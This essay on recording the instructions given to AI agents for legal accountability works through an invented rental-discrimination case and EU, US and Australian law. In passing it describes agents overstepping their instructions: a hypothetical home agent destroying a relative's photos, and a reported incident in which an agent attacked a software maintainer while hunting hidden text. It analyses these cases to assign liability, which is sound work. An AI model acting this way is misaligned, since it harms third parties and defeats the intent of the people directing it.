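Someone harmed by a company's agent has usually never seen the agent's instruction and has to find out what it was. Existing laws require companies to record parts of an agent's goal, but mostly for regulators to use.

An invented case shows what an outsider can get. Samira Haddad applies for a flat in an EU country through a letting agency, a firm that finds tenants for landlords. An employee tells the agency's AI agent to "shortlist the five applicants most likely to pay on time and stay for two years". The agent ranks 40 applicants, puts Haddad 14th and emails her a refusal that gives no reason. She earns four times the rent and suspects that her Arabic name counted against her.

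### Two kinds of record under the EU AI Act

The main record-keeping duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. The Act distinguishes the deployer from the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name. Under the current definitions, given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system works towards "explicit or implicit objectives", but companies have to document its *intended purpose*, which the provider sets before the agency types anything. This is the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

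Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. The logs must help people spot risks and major changes to the system, track its performance after sale, and monitor it in use. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to log. The one detailed list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, applies only to a category of biometric systems, which identify people remotely from features such as their faces. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. An investigator could use these logs to learn whose face the police searched for, but the logs need not record the reason for the search.

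The employee's sentence probably counts as "input data", which the Act defines as data provided to a system on the basis of which it produces an output. A careful company might therefore log it, though no provision expressly requires this. Article 12 arguably already implies such a duty, since nobody can tell whether a ranking signals a risk without knowing what the agent was ranking people for. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* similarly argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough when people and AI systems share the work. It proposes also recording changes of authority, the system's declared and observed roles, and who owned the final decision. A declared role such as "ranks applicants" would still leave out the two-year condition.

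The technical documentation comes closer to a written objective. Under Annex IV, it has to state the intended purpose, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the system is designed to optimise for". This resembles a Reward Report, and has the same limit: it describes the product and not the job. If the Act applied to Haddad's case, the records would look roughly like this:

| Record | What it would show | Who can read it |
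|---|---|---|
| Event log | The agent ranked 40 applicants on 4 May and put Haddad 14th | The agency or provider that controls the log; authorities |
| Technical documentation | The product ranks rental applicants and is designed to predict missed rent | The provider; authorities |
| Entry in the EU's public database | The product's intended purpose and a short account of how it works | Anyone |

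None of the three has to contain the employee's instruction. Their retention periods also differ. The provider keeps the technical documentation for ten years after the product goes on the market, while Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. If Haddad complained in the seventh month, the agency might still have access to a description of the product but have lawfully deleted the log of her refusal.

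#### The dates after the 2026 changes

Most of these duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, published on EUR-Lex, postponed them. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in some regulated products, according to the amended timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*.

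The regulation also exempts high-risk systems on the market before those dates unless their designs change significantly. A screening product sold in November 2027 and never redesigned could therefore stay outside the rules indefinitely. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which could make the statement of what a system optimises even shorter.

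Even after 2027, Haddad's case might not qualify, because Annex III does not list private letting. It does list systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, and an agent that predicts whether somebody will pay the rent arguably does that. If the agency had configured a general-purpose agent for such a use, the agency could become the provider and have to write the technical documentation. The original developer normally has to help with information and technical access, but under the 2026 changes it need not if it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

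#### Asking an authority for help

The Act gives Haddad no right to see the logs or the technical documentation, but a public body might see them for her. Under Article 77 as amended, bodies that enforce equality law can request documents through the national authority that supervises AI products, which must ask the provider or deployer for them where necessary. This power covers documents that companies create or maintain under the Act, so a goal record that the agency kept voluntarily might fall outside it.

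The European Commission's AI Office can also order a company to retain all the data and documents needed to assess whether it complied. Such an order could stop the six-month deletion, but the power applies only to some systems, mainly those whose developer also made the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms. It applies to deployers only if they are also the provider or belong to the provider's group. The AI Office may use what it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the Act, so Haddad could not count on receiving it for a lawsuit.

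### The right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people the right to ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it probably has little effect before then.

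Haddad can already use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. If a decision was fully automated and significantly affected her, Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her data and "meaningful information about the logic involved". The agency normally has one month to reply. It might answer that an employee looked over the shortlist before the refusals went out. Her request could still succeed, because the EU's Court of Justice held in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if somebody else relies on it heavily.

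In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court explained how much a company must disclose. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, which a mathematical formula alone would not provide. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see.

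For Haddad, the principles actually applied should include whatever test the agent used to decide who would stay for two years. She would get an explanation of that test, but not necessarily the words of the instruction. She would also have to trust the agency's account, and without a goal record, the agency may be unable to give an accurate one.

### Compensation for defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives people a stronger way to obtain evidence, but for fewer kinds of harm. It treats software as a product and AI developers as manufacturers, who must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if they were not at fault. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) notes that the harm must be an injury, damage to property, or the loss of data not used for work. The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026.

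The injured person does not have to be the buyer. Suppose a man tells his home assistant to tidy a photo album he shares with his sister, and the agent deletes her only copies of some family pictures. If she sues the developer, the case would go as follows:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the empty album and a notice that the agent had emptied it.
2. The court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court has to protect trade secrets, but they are not an automatic reason to refuse.
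3. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the developer does comply but the sister still faces excessive difficulty because of the technology's complexity, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided she shows that what it presumes is likely.
5. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

The outcome of this case could depend on the goal record. If the brother wrote "remove the blurred duplicates", the deletion is evidence of a defect, but if he wrote "delete everything", the developer can argue that the product followed his instruction.

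The sister can get the instruction this way only if the developer has it. If the agent ran on the brother's own computer, the record may be there, and because he is not the defendant, national rules would determine whether she could demand it from him. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order users of high-risk systems, as well as providers, to disclose evidence, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

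A record that was never made poses a harder problem still, because nobody has it at their disposal. The directive partly addresses this by also having courts presume that a product is defective when it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Its introductory text gives the example of a product that lacks logging required by law. A high-risk system without Article 12 logs could therefore count as defective. But Article 12 does not expressly require the instruction to be recorded, so leaving out only the instruction might not trigger the presumption.

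### Trading algorithms as a precedent

The EU already requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to document what their programs are meant to do. Under MiFID II, its main law on investment firms, a regulator can require these firms to describe the nature of their strategies, the limits on their systems, their main controls and their testing. Firms that trade at very high frequency must also store every order in sequence, including cancelled ones, for five years.

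Regulators need a description of the strategy as well as the orders because the orders alone can be ambiguous. A program that places and cancels 1,000 orders a minute might be updating its prices as the market moves, or it might be faking demand to mislead other traders. A regulator can compare the orders with the strategy the firm described and ask about any mismatch.

Two related rules require information similar to other parts of a goal record. Reports of completed trades must identify the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and, separately, the one responsible for carrying it out. When a firm makes a material change to its trading software, it must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. Under a similar rule, xAI would have had to record who approved each change to Grok's instructions.

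MiFID II is a limited precedent. A firm might satisfy the regulator with a fairly general description of its trading strategy, and an investor who lost money to an algorithm has no right under these rules to see that description. Trading strategies also last for weeks or years, whereas an office agent may get a new task every few minutes. A deployer could describe the agent's standing instructions in the way MiFID II requires, but would need software to record each request as it arrived.

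### Proposals in the United States and Australia

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on 21 July 2026. The U.S. Senate record lists no cosponsors and shows that the bill went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It was still pending there when the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine analysed it. The bill would let people use agents of their choice on online platforms with more than 50 million American customers, and would require the providers of those agents to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law.

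The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), a discussion draft that Warner released in June, would bar an agent from acting inconsistently with "the directions or reasonable expectations of the user", and no contract could waive this duty. The agent would have to keep real-time records of the actions it takes for the user and provide them on request, except any records the user told it to delete. It could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's express and specific permission. NIST would have 180 days to identify or write standards for limited, revocable permissions and for auditable records of agents' actions.

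The draft therefore creates a duty to follow directions but requires a record only of actions. For the shirt buyer who told an agent not to buy, the required record would show the purchase, but the buyer would still have to prove the instruction. A NIST standard for limited permissions could partly fix this, because it might record "search only". Adding a line to the draft that requires agents to keep the user's directions would fix it more directly.

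Outsiders would get even less, because the records go to the user and the FTC's complaints process is open to users, platforms and agents. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent misreads an instruction or goes beyond it. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office describes a plan for several agencies to work on harm to businesses and government from agents' fraud, misuse and genuine mistakes, but that work would lead to proposals and would not create a right to evidence.

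Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, considers it reasonable to demand records of agents' goals and how agents carried them out, but warns that reliable explanations of why an agent acted are not yet available. That warning applies to the goal an agent pursued, but the goal it was given arrives as text, so it is much easier to record and a law could require that record now. Better records would not remove another problem Goodman raises, which is that an agent has to infer many of a shopper's preferences, and an honest mistake may look much like an agent favouring its own provider.

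#### The FTC chair's remarks

The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, has taken a simple view of responsibility. Hennis reports that at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Ferguson compared agents to tools that do what someone tells them and resisted describing them as actors that "break loose". He added that where companies had described systems acting beyond human control, later reviews of the audit trails showed the systems following instructions. His conference remarks do not create a rule.

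An audit trail can support that conclusion only if it includes the instructions. What counts as "following instructions" also matters. In the July incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, the agent was pursuing the hidden text it had been told to find, but nobody had told it to attack a software maintainer. Ferguson's principle works well when a manager orders an agent to delete everything, but less well when the instruction was lawful and the agent chose the method. Hennis would divide responsibility by control, with the developer answering for the design and the limits it declared, and the deployer for the task, the access it granted and the supervision.

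Other American proposals focus on developers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley plans a bill to make technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents. A House Democrat has released a draft proposal that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Easier lawsuits would help outsiders get evidence, because each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other.

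#### The Australian committee

In Australia, a parliamentary committee on AI tabled its final report on 24 November 2026. *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (Neely, 2026) summarises Recommendation 22 as saying that the law must be able to hold a person or company accountable when agents do tasks for which that person or company would otherwise be responsible. A submission to the committee from the company ValiDATA AI dealt with proof. Among the things that should exist before an agent acts, it listed a clear record of what somebody asked, what the agent did and on what basis.

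Neely thinks such records are unnecessary for low-stakes work, and would require them once an agent spends money, commits the business or advises a customer. Haddad's refusal involves none of these. A threshold based only on the deployer's risks can miss decisions that deprive an outsider of a home without harming the deployer, so a better threshold would also account for the decision's effects on other people.

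### Haddad's claim

Haddad's best claim is for discrimination. The EU's Race Equality Directive covers housing that is available to the public. If she establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the agency has to prove that there was none. She does not have to show that anyone meant to discriminate.

At the start she has neither the agent's log nor the instruction it was given, so she needs evidence from outside the agency. A friend with the same income and a name common among the country's majority applies for the same flat and gets a viewing. One comparison is weak evidence because chance could explain the result, but an equality body could repeat the test with more applications. She also sends a GDPR request right away, before the agency deletes anything.

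Suppose the agency did keep a goal record. Its entries would help different people:

| Entry | Content | Whom it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact words | "Shortlist the five applicants most likely to pay on time and stay for two years." | The agency and the landlord, since neither asked for a particular ethnic group |
| System prompt | "Ignore nationality and ethnic origin." | The agency, slightly; good intentions are no defence, but they may affect the remedy |
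| Agent's restatement | "Rank by income, then by similarity to this landlord's longest-staying tenants." | Haddad, because the second test could favour people like the existing tenants |
| Author and authority | An agency employee confirmed the restatement at 10:02 | The developer and the landlord, against the agency |
| Material in context | Haddad's application and a list of 12 past tenants, with their names | Haddad, because the agent had names to compare |
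| Model version and settings | Everything needed to run the ranking again | Whoever the replay favours |

The restatement matters most because only it shows that "stay for two years" became "similar to earlier tenants". The instruction is neutral, and the log shows a rank of 14th, which could have many causes. The agency would have to prove that this similarity test did not disadvantage Haddad because of her origin. If the court instead treated the test as a neutral rule that happened to disadvantage her ethnic group, the agency would have to prove that it was an appropriate and necessary way to find reliable tenants. Her income and references would seem a fairer way to judge her reliability.

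A replay could go further by showing, for example, that the agent shortlisted her application in 4 of 50 runs under her own name and in 31 of 50 under her friend's, with nothing else changed. The agency would then find it very hard to prove that her name played no part.

If the landlord had instead written "nobody with an Arabic name" and the agency had passed this on, the record would prove the case against both of them, because the directive treats an instruction to discriminate as discrimination. A log of rankings could not prove the case as directly.

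Haddad cannot use the Product Liability Directive against the developer, because losing a flat is not an injury, property damage or lost data. The agency might sue the developer for breach of contract, but would have to prove that the software did not do what the contract required. The system prompt would help the agency if the replay showed that the agent had not followed the prompt. The developer would reply that an employee had approved the restatement.

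#### If the record is missing

In this claim, a missing record mostly hurts the agency. In *Meister* (2012), a job applicant who had been turned down twice wanted to know whom the employer had hired. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to know, but that a court could count the employer's refusal to disclose anything among the facts that suggested discrimination. In *Danfoss* (1989), a pay system was so opaque that women could not tell why they earned less, and the Court made the employer prove that the system was fair. If the agency could not say what it had told its agent to look for, it would struggle to prove that the reason was lawful and would have little evidence against the developer.

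The result reverses when the burden of proof stays with the injured person. A colleague who lost files because of an agent and sued for negligence would usually have to prove what the deployer did wrong. Without a record of the instruction, the colleague could not show who was at fault, and so might lose the case.

Disputes often end before anyone examines the system's goal. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, was refused a flat after the screening company SafeRent gave her a low score. She joined a lawsuit claiming that the scores discriminated against Black and Hispanic renters who used housing vouchers. SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million in 2024 without admitting fault, so no court had to decide what the score was designed to reward.

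### Would a duty to keep records make them worse?

A company that expects its goal records to be used in court has a reason to make them look lawful. It might record "find suitable tenants in accordance with the law" and discuss what it really wants by telephone. On this argument, a legal duty to record goals would produce many harmless statements and make the true goal harder to find.

There is good evidence that companies respond to legal risk by keeping fewer records. Google trained its employees to be careful about what they wrote, and deleted internal chats after 24 hours unless someone chose to save them. In the US government's case over Google's search business, Judge Amit Mehta criticised the company in 2024 for going to great lengths to avoid leaving a paper trail, but imposed no penalty for this.

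Courts can let a jury assume that a missing record would have hurt the company that failed to keep it. In Epic Games' 2023 case against Google, Judge James Donato told the jury that it could infer this about deleted chats, and the jury found for Epic. But American federal courts can normally draw that inference about lost electronic records only if a party meant to deprive the other side of them, and the duty to preserve records starts only when a lawsuit is foreseeable. Neither rule covers a company that never wrote down the goal it gave its agent. A court can hold the lack of a record against that company only when some other law requires the record, or when the company has to prove its innocence, as in discrimination cases.

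A second reply is to reward good records. Warner's draft would presume that an agent complies with its duties if an independent body has certified it, though the FTC could rebut that presumption. Such a reward needs limits, or a firm could gain protection by keeping tidy records of a bad goal. American law suggests where to draw the line. Lawyers cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident in a claim for damages, but they can use the facts its investigators gathered. Hospitals can withhold certain safety analyses, but not the patient's medical record. The law could likewise keep a firm's review of why its agent went wrong confidential, to encourage candour, while letting the person harmed see the instruction the agent was given.

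The third reply is to have an outside body keep the record, so that the firm cannot later change its story in its own favour. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian traveller won a refund partly because he had saved a screenshot of the wrong advice the airline's chatbot gave him. Haddad could not have done the same, because she never saw the agency's instruction. A regulator or trade body could hold a sealed copy of the instruction and release it if a court ordered. This would settle what the instruction was and when the agency gave it, but it would not make a vague instruction any clearer.

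Having software save the words that reach the agent protects against vagueness better than having somebody write a statement for the file. An agent told only to "find suitable tenants in accordance with the law" will choose badly or supply its own test, which the restatement would then reveal. A firm that gave vague instructions to keep its record clean would therefore have a less useful agent, whereas employees in the Google example could talk by telephone and still get the work done.

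A replay can also test whether a self-serving sentence in the goal changed the agent's behavior. If the agent ranks applicants the same way without "Ignore nationality and ethnic origin", the sentence had no effect, and a court should give it little credit.

A firm could still avoid stating its goal by giving the agent examples. An employee could attach files on 12 tenants the landlord had liked and write "more like these". The written instruction would look innocent because only the attachments would show the preference. The record should therefore include the attachments, although they contain other tenants' personal data, which the agency may have to delete long before the dispute is over.
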